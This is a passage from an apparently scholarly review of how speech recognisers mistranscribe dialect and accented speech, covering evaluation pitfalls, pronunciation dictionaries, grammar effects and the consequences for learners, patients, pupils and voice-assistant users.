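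Error rates can also depend on how researchers average them. Suppose a model inserts six phones in a recording of two phones and makes no errors in another of 98 phones. Dividing total errors by total reference phones gives 6%, while averaging the two rates, 300% and 0%, gives 150%. Very short references are a problem in disordered speech. For one recording of a person with aphasia, *HuPER* reports a PFER of 322.5%, which it attributes to a short reference and many inserted phones.

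### One model, two scores on Buckeye

Li and colleagues and *HuPER* both report PFER per phone and test the same ZIPA model on Buckeye and on DoReCo South-England. Both report 17.89% on South-England, but on Buckeye Li and colleagues report 12.04% and *HuPER* reports 31.24%. The table compares all seven recognisers that appear in both papers, including two older ones, Allosaurus and Allophant.

| Recogniser | Buckeye, Li and colleagues | Buckeye, *HuPER* | South-England, both papers |
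|---|---|---|---|
| Allosaurus | 15.24 | 44.03 | 25.36 |
| Allophant | 16.05 | 35.04 | 24.13 |
| Wav2Vec2Phoneme | 12.50 | 27.50 | 18.57 |
| MultIPA | 18.69 | 18.69 | 23.31 |
| ZIPA, CTC | 12.04 | 31.24 | 17.89 |
| ZIPA, CTC with extra recordings | 12.05 | 31.05 | 17.12 |
| POWSM | 12.63 | 31.63 | 18.33 |

The formula is an unlikely cause, since a different formula should have changed the South-England scores too. Preprocessing is a more plausible cause. Li and colleagues took their English test sets from Koel Labs and from Zhu and colleagues, who kept only short stretches of the Buckeye interviews. *HuPER* describes Buckeye only as conversational speech with human phonetic annotation, and does not say how the interviews were divided. Longer segments, the interviewer's voice, or labels for laughter and noise could each raise the error.

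But different preprocessing does not explain why MultIPA's score stayed the same while the other six rose by 15 to 29 points, which moved it from worst of the seven in one paper to best in the other. All five of its English scores match those of Li and colleagues to two decimal places, although *HuPER* states that it recomputed every baseline in a single pipeline. Three of the six increases are also whole numbers: 15.00 points for Wav2Vec2Phoneme, and 19.00 for POWSM and for ZIPA with extra recordings. New audio segments would rarely produce that, so a mistake in compiling the table is also possible, but neither paper states the cause.

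The choice of baseline matters when claiming progress on casual speech. *HuPER* reports 7.36% on Buckeye for its own recogniser, which is 76% below its figure for ZIPA but only 39% below the one Li and colleagues report. The papers also disagree on EpaDB, the recordings of Argentinian speakers. The same ZIPA model scores 17.38% in one and 11.75% in the other, while POWSM scores 11.86% in both, so the ranking of the two models reverses.

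### What a comparison must hold fixed

Recognisers can be compared only on the same audio, cut at the same points and scored against the same references. A paper should state whether its transcribers worked from scratch or corrected transcripts generated from a dictionary. Having two people transcribe a sample independently shows how much of the remaining error is disagreement between humans. A score copied from another paper is comparable only if the audio, cuts, references and transcription method all match.

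Evaluators also need to convert every model's output to a common set of symbols and report the metric's formula, including how they averaged the scores. Decoding settings also affect scores. When Li and colleagues changed only the weight that POWSM gives to its CTC output, its PFER on Tusom fell from 33.5% to 22.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues created PRiSM partly to standardise such evaluations. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but any errors in its references affect everyone who uses it, and one of PRiSM's three English transcription tests is L2-ARCTIC.

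Comparisons between social groups also need to measure how often each group departs from the dictionary pronunciations in the recordings used. In the example with two groups, a model that transcribed everyone equally well produced a difference of 12 points, while one that ignored every departure produced a difference of zero. Evaluators can tell these models apart by having people transcribe a sample from each group by ear and scoring the models separately on the phones where the speaker and the dictionary differ.

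## Dialect errors in recognisers that output words

Word recognisers are easier to test in one respect. The correct output is "cold" whether or not the speaker pronounces the d, so evaluators can compare groups of speakers using ordinary written transcripts. These comparisons usually show more errors for dialect speakers, but pronunciation is only one possible cause. Dialects also differ from the standard in grammar and vocabulary, and researchers have often recorded different groups with different equipment.

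### Decoding with a pronunciation dictionary

An older word recogniser scores each possible word sequence W against the recording X and outputs the one with the highest score:

score(W) = P(W) · Σ P(Q | W) · P(X | Q), summed over the pronunciations Q that the dictionary lists for W

The language model gives P(W), the probability of the words before the recogniser considers the recording. The dictionary gives P(Q | W), the probability of each listed pronunciation given the words, and the acoustic model gives P(X | Q), which measures how well the recording fits that pronunciation. The recogniser assigns zero probability to any pronunciation missing from the dictionary, however many people use it.

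Suppose someone says "It was cold last Sunday" and pronounces "cold" as [kol]. The language model considers "cold" nine times as likely as "coal" in this sentence, but the recording fits K OW L 50 times as well as K OW L D. The relative scores are then:

| Word | Pronunciations in the dictionary | Language model | Acoustic fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coal | K OW L | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| cold | K OW L D | 9 | 1 | 9 |
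| cold | K OW L D (60%), K OW L (40%) | 9 | 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 50 = 20.6 | 185 |

When a speaker pronounces "cold" without the final "d", a recogniser whose dictionary lists only the full form writes "coal", even though "cold" fits the context better. If the dictionary also lists the reduced form, the recogniser chooses "cold" by a wide margin.

This kind of error happens only when another word fits the sounds better, and shorter pronunciations tend to have more competing words. Mojarad and Tang note that "test" without its final t has 21 neighbours (words that differ from it by one sound), including "guess" and "ten".

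The acoustic model can partly make up for a missing dictionary entry because developers train it by matching dictionary pronunciations to recordings. If many of the training speakers said [kol] for "cold", the model learns that a D can be almost silent, so [kol] fits K OW L D better than in the example. The mislabelling that biases a phone recogniser can therefore help a word recogniser if the training data includes speakers of the dialect.

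### Models trained on spelling

Some newer recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, do not use a pronunciation dictionary. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 first learns from untranscribed audio and then learns to output letters using CTC. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and writes text with a decoder. When these models train on a recording of "cold" pronounced [kol], the label is "cold", the output users want. With enough such recordings, they could learn that people pronounce the word with or without the final [d].

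Many recognisers that output words have been trained on few recordings of dialect speech. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen, 2023) tested a wav2vec 2.0 model that had learned spelling from 100 hours of audiobooks, using the same L2-ARCTIC recordings that researchers use to test phone recognisers. When a Mandarin speaker read "simple", the model wrote "simbol", and it turned "his" into "ease". It had no separate language model to steer it towards real words, so its output stayed close to the sounds.

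The same model also recognised some unfamiliar pronunciations fairly well. Annotators judged that Spanish speakers pronounced the English th correctly 39.7% of the time, but the model's spelling implied a th 74.1% of the time. For the vowel of "boy" in Hindi speakers' English, annotators accepted 95% of pronunciations, but the model recognised only 57.5%. A trained listener's sense of how non-standard a sound is is therefore a poor guide to whether a recogniser will get the word wrong.

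Word-sequence probabilities can help a recogniser, for example by favouring "cold" over "coal". But if the speaker's grammar differs from that of most training text, the same probabilities can cause the recogniser to output standard grammar instead of what the speaker said. Whisper's decoder learns these probabilities during training, and developers can add a language model to wav2vec 2.0 to supply them.

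### The 2020 comparison and the quality of the recordings

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The Black speakers' interviews came from CORAAL and the white speakers' from a Californian collection.

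To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and the gap was just as large. According to a review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), they also ran three language models, including GPT-2, on the speakers' words. On average, the models predicted the Black speakers' words better. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the products' acoustic models.

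The matched phrases are good evidence that wording was not the whole cause. But they provide little evidence about grammar, because a phrase that white speakers also used is unlikely to contain a construction specific to African American English. The three language models may also have differed from those in the products.

Comparing speakers on the same words does not control for differences in recording. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, point out that linguists collected the CORAAL interviews at different times and with different equipment. In the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, error rates were highest for speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, while those for speakers from Rochester, New York, were close to those of white Californians. Koenecke and colleagues attributed this to the density of dialect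 features in each place. However, the Princeville interviews were recorded on magnetic tape and the Rochester ones digitally.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov tested this explanation with a professionally recorded documentary in which Black residents of Princeville talk about everyday topics. Whisper's WER was 56% on the CORAAL interviews from Princeville, 29% on 316 utterances from the documentary, and 25% to 27% on interviews from two places in Georgia. The 27-point difference between the two sets of Princeville recordings is larger than the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers in the 2020 study, although the two studies used different recognisers.

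People may speak more formally to a film crew than to an interviewer, so the documentary does not isolate the effect of the equipment. Princeville speech also differs in wording. Language models trained on transcripts from the other CORAAL locations mostly predicted the Princeville transcripts much less well than the rest. Recording quality probably inflated the 2020 gap, but the documentary includes no comparable recordings of white speakers, so it cannot be used to estimate by how much.

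### Eleven features in the Pacific Northwest

The Pacific Northwest English corpus avoids much of this problem because its creators recorded all groups in one region to a consistent standard. In 2022, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew used speech from this region to test a transcription tool built on Microsoft's recogniser. Mojarad and Tang cite the study's finding that phonological features of the speakers' dialects accounted for up to 20% of errors. Consonant cluster reduction was the most common source of errors linked to African American English.

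*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used the corpus to test four commercial recognisers as they were in 2022. Sixteen speakers, four from each group, read words inserted into the phrase "write ___ today", so every speaker used the same grammar and vocabulary.

| WER by group | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
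| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

Because the wording was fixed and the recordings were comparable, the remaining gap probably comes from how people sounded. Scott and colleagues annotated eleven features to find which sounds were responsible, including cluster reduction, f for th, dropped r's, and whether "cot" and "caught" or "pin" and "pen" have the same vowel. They conclude that vowel differences drive the gap, especially for African American speakers who distinguish "cot" from "caught".

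Their counts are too small to support this. They report how often errors coincided with three of the features: the two vowel features and cluster reduction. For Apple's recogniser, 13 of 1,854 errors for African American speakers and 10 of 1,218 for white speakers coincided with these features. The three features therefore account for 3 of the 636 additional errors. Cluster reduction was also no more common among the African American speakers, with about eight instances per speaker in both groups.

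Scott and colleagues also compare the phones people heard with the dictionary pronunciation of the words the recogniser wrote. The error rates were 42% to 54% lower than the word error rate, which they take as evidence that acoustic modelling is the main source of bias. But a wrong word usually shares some sounds with the right one, so a phone-based score would be lower whatever caused the error. The score also counts an error when a speaker says [tes] and the recogniser correctly writes "test".

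Some relevant differences in sound involve rhythm rather than individual phones. In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) compared word error rates with seven measures of rhythm in read speech. Word error rates were higher for African American English speakers whose vowels varied more in length. A pronunciation dictionary does not record vowel length of this kind, so adding variants to it would not help.

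### Newcastle English

In contrast, *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) identified plausible linguistic causes for thousands of individual errors. Serditova and Tang ran interviews with 83 speakers through Rev AI, a commercial recogniser set to British English. They chose it because it did better on Newcastle speech than three alternatives, though its WER was still about 32%. Two phoneticians listened to the recordings and classified 3,005 errors.

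| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "like" became "lake" |
| Vocabulary | 19.6% | "aye", meaning "yes" |
| Standardisation | 9.8% | "me life" became "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8% | "me night" became "midnight" |
| Other | 2.0% | "maths" became "math" |

Vowels caused most of the pronunciation errors. Many Newcastle speakers pronounce the vowel of "say" without the usual glide at the end, and Rev AI wrote "see" for "say" or "seeing" for "saying" 36 times. Acoustic measurements of 12 speakers supported a link between the missing glide and these errors. A woman with clear glides had one such error, while two speakers with the local vowels had 12 and 15. Glides did not fully predict the number of errors, since two women with similar glides had one and five.

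The shares overstate the role of dialect in the total error rate. The phoneticians excluded errors due to noise or overlapping speech, and any they could not confidently link to a dialect feature. Pronunciation therefore accounts for 60.8% of the errors they attributed to dialect, not 60.8% of all errors. They also did not classify errors for speakers of standard southern English, and the recogniser may also have transcribed "say" as "see" for some of them.

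A dictionary-based recogniser would write "lake" for "like" if its dictionary listed only the standard vowels. A model trained on spelling could make the same mistake if its training data included few Newcastle speakers. Rev AI does not disclose its design, so either could explain the error. The standardisation errors more closely resemble the bias of phone recognisers, because the output keeps the meaning but replaces what the speaker said with the standard form. That may suit someone dictating a letter, but not a researcher who needs to know whether the speaker said "me" or "my".

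### Cluster reduction with and without a language model

If a recogniser gets a reduced word wrong because it sounds like another word, context should help. Mojarad and Tang tested this in 2025 by transcribing their interviews from Washington, DC, with wav2vec 2.0, both on its own and with a language model that uses sequences of up to five words.

The language model made the recogniser more accurate overall, but a reduced cluster still raised the WER of the utterance by 3.1 percentage points with it, compared with 2.6 without it. On the words that speakers could reduce, the language model lowered errors from 12,734 to 8,283. Errors in which the recogniser wrote a neighbour of the word fell proportionally more, from 1,006 to 277, or from 7.9% to 3.3% of the total.

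Confusion with similar words did occur, but rarely, and context resolved much of it. The test overstated how well the language model would do in ordinary use, because the model's training text included the transcripts of the same interviews. The count of neighbours may also be too low. It requires a difference of exactly one sound, so "coal" for a "cold" pronounced [kol] would not count, even though this is the error most directly expected from a missing dictionary entry.

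### Pronunciation and grammar compared

Grammar can also cause errors. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "he be working", which means he usually works. Google's recogniser and Mozilla's DeepSpeech made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be".

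*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared a pronunciation feature with a grammatical one on the same recognisers. The pronunciation feature was cluster reduction, limited to words ending in two consonants. The grammatical one was the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "They walking too fast". Speakers omit the verb only in the present tense and only where standard English allows a contraction such as "they're".

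The study used 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers, recorded between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 4,891 had a consonant cluster that the speaker could reduce but no place for "is" or "are", 2,706 had a place for "is" or "are" but no such cluster, and 2,439 had both. Each recogniser received at least 30 seconds of audio around each utterance so it could use the context. Regression models then estimated how much each feature raised the error rate, allowing for age, gender and other differences between speakers.

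Two of the five recognisers were built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, and have separate acoustic models, pronunciation dictionaries and language models. The wav2vec 2.0 models have neither a dictionary nor a separate language model. The Whisper model is the smallest English version. In the table, "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Recogniser | Overall WER | Odds ratio for the word with the cluster | WER points added by a reduced cluster | WER points added by a missing "is" or "are" |
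|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 2,500 training hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.3 n.s. | 13.6 |
| Kaldi, 250 training hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 0.8 n.s. | 9.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 1.7 n.s. | 11.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Whisper, tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 | 0.5 n.s. | 11.7 |

The odds ratio is the odds of transcribing a fully pronounced word correctly divided by the odds for a reduced word. If a recogniser got half of the reduced words right, an odds ratio of 2.16 would mean it got 68% of the fully pronounced ones right, and 1.23 would mean 55%.

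Cluster reduction made all five recognisers more likely to get the affected word wrong, but had little effect on the rest of the utterance. A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance by about 10 to 14 points. When both features occurred together, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude moderate interactions.

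The two recognisers with a pronunciation dictionary have the highest odds ratios, as expected if missing entries cause errors. But this ranking did not hold in utterances that contained both features, where the odds ratios were about 1.5 and 1.6 for Kaldi and about 1.8 for both wav2vec 2.0 models. Whisper showed no significant effect in these utterances. Some of wav2vec 2.0's errors may be faithful transcriptions of the speaker's pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang noticed that it often wrote "tes" for "test", which counts as an error because CORAAL uses standard spelling. They did not count how often this happened.

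They also did not examine what the recognisers wrote where speakers omitted "is" or "are". The recognisers may have inserted the verb, because standard English requires it. CORAAL transcribes the omission as spoken, so each insertion is an error. In a four-word utterance such as "They walking too fast", an added "are" produces a WER of 25%. If all the utterances were that short, insertions in about half of them would be enough to explain the result.

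Indirect evidence suggests that these recognisers may favour standard grammar, a counterpart to the bias towards standard pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang cite research by Magaro and colleagues in which three recent recognisers outperformed human listeners on coherent sentences but only matched them when the words were scrambled. Recognisers that depend so heavily on familiar word sequences are likely to struggle with unfamiliar grammar. Another study they cite found that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models.

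### Shares of the error, and the limits of the comparison

These results do not show how much of the racial gap is due to pronunciation or grammar, because the study has no white speakers and includes only utterances in which at least one of the features could occur. A feature's share also depends on how often it occurs, and reduced clusters are much more common than missing copulas. Averaged over the five recognisers, a missing copula added 11.8 points and a reduced cluster added 1.2, so reduced clusters would have to occur in roughly ten times as many utterances to cause as many errors.

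The comparison is also biased against finding an effect of pronunciation, because the labels for cluster reduction are unreliable. Alignment software decided whether each cluster was reduced, and Mojarad and Tang compared 2,714 of its decisions with those of two human annotators. The software agreed with one annotator 64% of the time and with the other 41%, and the annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time. The labels for the copula were much more reliable, because people could check them against the written transcripts.

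Mislabelling some reduced words as "full" and vice versa makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks the measured difference. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, gives a rough idea of how much. It was 0.29 between the software and the first annotator. If that annotator was always right, the true effect would be about 3.4 times (1/0.29) as large as the measured one. This would raise the average from 1.2 to about 4 points, still well below the effect of a missing copula. But kappa between the software and the second annotator was only 0.06. If that annotator was right, the labels contain too little information for a useful estimate.

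The exact size of the copula effect is uncertain because the share of utterances without the verb varied between CORAAL locations, and the regressions did not account for location. Some of the 10 to 14 points may therefore reflect old tape recordings, the problem that Li, Cohen and Pakhomov identified. The recordings are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it was large in all five recognisers.

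Larger models and more training data lowered the overall error rate without clearly reducing the effect of either feature. Mojarad and Tang also cite Metzger and colleagues, who compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Mojarad and Tang's own evidence on scale comes from only two pairs of models, which include no large version of Whisper and no recogniser built around a large language model.

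### Does the encoder lose the dialect form?

A recogniser could mistranscribe a reduced word because its encoder doesn't represent the pronunciation, or because a later stage maps it to the wrong word. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper small, which have 12 layers each. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict facts about a word from each layer's activity. If a probe succeeds on speakers it was not trained on, that layer's activity must contain information related to the fact.

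The test used 6,760 words from African American speakers in Washington, DC, and Detroit, about half of them reduced. It left out "cold" and other words with l or r before the final consonant, because speakers can also weaken the l or r. The probes distinguished reduced from full clusters with roughly 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% when Mojarad and Tang shuffled the labels. The activity during the first consonant was often enough to predict whether the second would follow. But the labels came from the same kind of alignment software, so the probes may partly have learned the software's labelling patterns.

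Another set of probes tested whether the encoders retained the identity of the missing consonant. These probes learned to distinguish reduced "nt" words from reduced "nd" words, using only the encoders' activity during the n. They then identified the endings of fully pronounced words with a peak accuracy of 93% to 96%. The activity during the n therefore still differed between a reduced "want" and a reduced "hand", in a way that matched the full forms.

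Mojarad and Tang interpret this as evidence that the encoders represent reduction as a systematic variant rather than a simple deletion. The difference could come from traces of the t or d in the audio, such as a change in the length of the n. But the encoders process the whole utterance, so they may also have recognised the word, and a probe that can distinguish "want" from "hand" does not need to detect any trace of the final consonant.

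The encoders seem to retain much of the information needed to write the correct word. If so, the errors would arise mainly in later stages, such as Whisper's decoder. Similarly, ZIPA's internal activity in PRiSM contained far more information about the speaker's accent than its transcripts did. However, the probing study did not test any output, and it used a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had not yet been trained to transcribe. Its results make it less likely that the encoder loses this information, but they do not show that a decoder overrides the dialect form.

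### How much a dictionary can explain

The main reason to think that the dictionary directly causes dialect errors is the way older recognisers calculate their scores. Kaldi's higher odds ratios in one of the two datasets are consistent with this explanation, but the Kaldi recognisers also differ from the others in training data and language models. A proper test would add the reduced forms to Kaldi's dictionary and leave everything else unchanged.

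Pronunciation differences can cause errors even when a recogniser has no pronunciation dictionary. The fixed phrases in the Pacific Northwest study and the vowels in Newcastle both suggest that differences in sound matter, and wav2vec 2.0, which uses no dictionary, makes more errors on reduced words. For such models, a more plausible cause is too little training speech from the dialect. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a recogniser on Black speech reduced the gap between Black and white tutors but did not eliminate it.

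A better dictionary or more varied pronunciations would not solve the problems with missing copulas, local words such as "aye", or poor recordings. Mojarad and Tang also cite research on Dutch and Mandarin by Feng and colleagues, who found that pronunciation differences explained only a fraction of the bias between groups, both in hybrid recognisers and in models trained directly on text.

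## What these errors do to speakers

Speech software can fail people in two opposite ways when their pronunciation differs from the dictionary's. The first is to write the standard form anyway, so that a language learner's mistake or a patient's symptom disappears from the transcript. The second, which fixing the first can cause, is to transcribe the speaker faithfully but mark a correct dialect form as wrong because it doesn't match a single standard pronunciation.

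### Two failures in one scoring program

A program might show someone a word, record them reading it aloud, run the recording through a phone recogniser and mark every difference from the canonical pronunciation as a mistake. It would correctly mark a mistake when a learner reads "cold" as [gold], but it would also wrongly mark one when a speaker of African American English reads it as [kol].

| What the speaker said | Recogniser that follows the dictionary | Recogniser that follows the speaker |
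|---|---|---|
| Learner: [gold] | Writes [kold], so the program misses the mistake | Writes [gold], so the program catches the mistake |
| Dialect speaker: [kol] | Writes [kold], so the program accepts the word | Writes [kol], so the program marks the d as missing |

The biased recogniser gives the dialect speaker the right result by accident. A more accurate one helps the learner but penalises the dialect speaker, unless the developers also add [kol] to the accepted pronunciations. But the program would then accept [kol] from a learner who was aiming for the standard form and dropped the d by mistake.

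*Mispronunciation Detection Without L2 Pronunciation Dataset in Low-Resource Setting* (2025), which describes a program for learners of the Swedish spoken in Finland, calls a missed mistake a false acceptance, and a correct pronunciation that the program marks as wrong a false rejection. The usual scores are:

recall = mistakes caught / (mistakes caught + false acceptances)

precision = mistakes caught / (mistakes caught + false rejections)

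Suppose a class makes 100 mistakes, and the program catches 60 of them but also rejects 30 correct dialect forms. Recall is 60% and precision is 67%. Both figures would be the same whether the 30 false rejections were spread across the class or all affected the same three pupils.

The Finland Swedish program's developers put precision first. They aimed mainly at standard pronunciation but accepted some established dialect features. They included as many dialects as possible, even though this might lower the program's scores. They wanted learners to be understood rather than to sound like native speakers.

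Going by the PEDBench results, a program built on a ZIPA model would miss between half and three quarters of learners' mistakes, depending on which group of annotators was right. The opposite failure, treating correct speech as wrong, has been measured in the Irish recogniser that scored native speakers below a group with many probable learners.

### Language teaching

Learners can also practise with an ordinary word recogniser by checking whether the word they meant appears on the screen. The value of this feedback depends on the rest of the sentence, as researchers found when they tested Google Translate on recordings of Quebec francophones. The speakers pronounced English words beginning with th, h or a vowel, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Only some of the sentences made the word easy to predict.

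In predictable sentences, Google Translate transcribed correct pronunciations more accurately than incorrect ones. In unpredictable sentences, its accuracy on both was between those two levels. Context therefore helped it recognize words that learners pronounced correctly, but also made it more likely to hide their mistakes. A teacher looking for mistakes could use sentences that do not give the word away, but Google Translate would then get more of the correct pronunciations wrong.

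In one test, Google Translate was much better at showing mistakes that produce another real word, such as "tree" for "three", than those that produce a non-word, such as "tink" for "think". The test measured the accuracy of the transcripts, not whether learners who rely on such feedback end up with worse pronunciation.

Many departures from dictionary pronunciation do not need correcting. For *CARB* (2026), a dataset for testing recognisers on accented speech, three English tutors judged 402 recordings of two speakers. All three wanted a correction in only 6% of the recordings, and in each of those the accent had changed the meaning. All three accepted about 62%, and they disagreed about the other 32%. The annotators of L2-ARCTIC marked about five departures from the dictionary per sentence. The two datasets used different speakers and sentences, but a program that flagged every departure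 would probably correct learners far more often than these tutors would.

### Speech clinics

*K-Function* (2025), which presents software for assessing children's language, notes that recognisers often write "bird" even when a child pronounces it in a non-standard way. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) argues that the strong language modelling that keeps word error rates low also makes recognisers replace disordered sounds with the nearest valid phoneme. It adds that clinicians describe disordered speech by features such as precision and voicing, so even a list of wrong phonemes would omit much of what they need.

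These arguments are based on how recognisers work, not on counts of missed symptoms. In PRiSM, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much clinical information phone transcripts retain by using a small neural network to detect, from the transcripts alone, which children had a speech disorder. The network scored 91.7 and 99.4 with transcripts from the two ZIPA models, while guessing would score 41.8. So even recognisers with a strong bias towards standard pronunciation can leave enough evidence in their transcripts to detect a disorder.

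The transcripts were less useful for rating the intelligibility of people with dysarthria. For English speakers, the predicted ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.57 with the true ratings when the network used ZIPA's transcripts, and about 0.75 when it used ZIPA's internal activity. Neither test checks whether the transcripts show which sounds a patient gets wrong.

Clinicians can also mistake a dialect for a disorder, with or without software. *Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* found that typically developing children who spoke African American English used the past-tense ending on regular verbs 70% of the time, compared with 98% for speakers of Southern White English. A test that treated each missing ending as a symptom would wrongly find symptoms in about 30% of these verbs among healthy speakers of African American English.

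In that study, people scored grammar, but speech software could cause the same problem through pronunciation. Consonant cluster reduction can remove the t sound at the end of "walked", so a faithful transcription would read "walk" and appear to be missing the past tense.

*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) examines a British automated test for early signs of dementia. The 1,395 participants, who answered 14 questions from a virtual agent, included 202 healthy people who spoke English alongside Somali, Chinese or a South Asian language. The software wrongly classified 28% to 37% of healthy multilingual speakers as cognitively impaired, compared with 12% to 16% of healthy monolingual speakers.

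Pronunciation may have contributed, but Pahar and colleagues did not show that it was the cause. The error rates of three word recognisers did not differ significantly across the language groups. This is weak evidence that they transcribed everyone equally well, because only 14 of the 101 South Asian participants had a human transcript for comparison. The classifiers also used features of the voice and word choice, and had been trained mostly on monolingual speakers, so the disparity could arise even with perfect transcripts. All the multilingual participants were healthy, so the study does not show how well the software detects dementia in these communities.

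### Reading tests

A program that scores reading aloud can compare a recogniser's output with the printed text. If the recogniser writes the printed word whatever the child says, the program misses reading mistakes. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) lists such cases for Dutch children, though they were rare in its tests. The best single model accepted 11 recordings with errors in one collection and three in another. One recording stopped partway through "blazen" (to blow), but the model wrote the whole word. In another, the model left out a false start.

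The opposite failure could affect many more answers. *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read* included words that African American English and mainstream American English pronounce differently. Children used the African American English form on 31.8% of trials with these words, and every child used it at least once. The researchers accepted both forms and scored 94.4% of all words as correct.

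If half the words on a test differed in this way and the test accepted only the mainstream forms, the children's score would fall by about 17 percentage points, to 77%, even though they had read every word just as well. This hypothetical calculation includes the dialect vowels they used in 2.8% of the other words. Children do use dialect forms in formal testing. *Performance of Elementary-Grade African American Students on the Gray Oral Reading Tests* examined 65 typically developing pupils in the second to fifth grades, most of whom used African American English while reading passages written in Standard American English.

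There is less evidence that software makes this worse than human scoring does. SoapBox Labs, which specialises in children's speech, makes software that estimates how likely it is that a child said the expected word. Researchers compared it with trained assessors on answers from American kindergarten pupils. At its most lenient setting, it accepted 87% of the vocabulary answers that assessors had accepted from Black children and 86% of those from white children. For reading single words, the figures were 88% and 85%. It did poorly for both groups when children had to blend separate sounds into a word, accepting only 28% and 26%.

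These results do not rule out dialect bias. They compare children by race, and not all Black children speak African American English. The assessors may also have rejected dialect forms, in which case the software could agree with them and still be unfair. Six of the 17 vocabulary words ended in "-ing" or "-er", as in "sinking" and "ladder", and speakers of African American English often pronounce these endings differently. Rescoring the answers with both pronunciations accepted would show how many children lost points for their dialect.

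### Voice assistants and dictation

Error rates do not measure the effort people put into avoiding errors. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 users of voice technology about this effort in interviews and online questionnaires between 2023 and 2025. All described themselves as speakers of underrepresented American dialects. Of these, 86 were in Atlanta, mostly African American; 61 were on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, including speakers of French Creole; 43 were in Miami Beach, many of them Caribbean or Latino; and 25 were in Tucson, most of them Native American.

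When a device did not understand them, 83% of respondents repeated themselves. The Atlanta questionnaire had fewer options, so the next four figures cover only the other three places.

| Response when the device failed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Spoke louder | 73% |
| Spoke more slowly | 71% |
| Enunciated more | 67% |
| Changed words or phrases | 60% |
| Stopped using the technology | 50% |
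| Imitated the voice assistant | 27% |
| Asked someone else to operate it | 22% |

One Gulf Coast participant described using a "white voice" with Siri, Apple's assistant. In Tucson, 80% said they stopped using the technology, compared with 36% on the Gulf Coast. The questionnaire listed stopping among possible responses to a device failing, so some may have meant that they gave up only on that occasion.

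Just over half of the participants said the technology did not consider their culture, ethnicity or race. Many concluded that developers had not designed it for people like them, yet blamed themselves when it failed. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Still, 75% were willing to provide voice samples to improve the technology, and 63% to pay for a better service. Liang and Wassink argue that companies should pay people for such samples and give their communities a say in development.

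The study is good evidence of what its participants did and felt, but it did not measure how often recognisers misunderstood them. It also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who sometimes repeat themselves to voice assistants too. Participants volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for their communities as a whole. Pronunciation was only one of the causes they described. Some had trouble with slang, song titles and the names of Black friends, which a recogniser can get wrong even when it identifies every sound.

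People who change their speech for a device also make its errors harder to detect. If a company tests its recogniser on recordings of real requests, those recordings will contain the louder, slower and more standard speech that users have learned to produce, and the company may underestimate the error rate for their ordinary speech.

Speakers do not always want a recogniser to preserve their pronunciation in writing. For *Automatic transcription and (de)standardisation*, Markl, Wallington and colleagues (2023) worked with isiXhosa speakers in Langa, a township in Cape Town, on a tool for transcribing voice messages. They asked five people to compare transcripts of the same recordings. When a speaker had shortened "kengoku" to "kengok", one participant preferred the short spelling because it matched what she said, while others thought it was wrong because a letter was missing.

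Markl and colleagues warn that a tool that always writes the formal standard could bring it into private messages, where many users may find it alienating, and that this might change how they use the language. The tool is still in development, so this is a prediction, but the participants' disagreement is a reason to let users choose between a faithful and a standard transcript.

### Inferring who a speaker is

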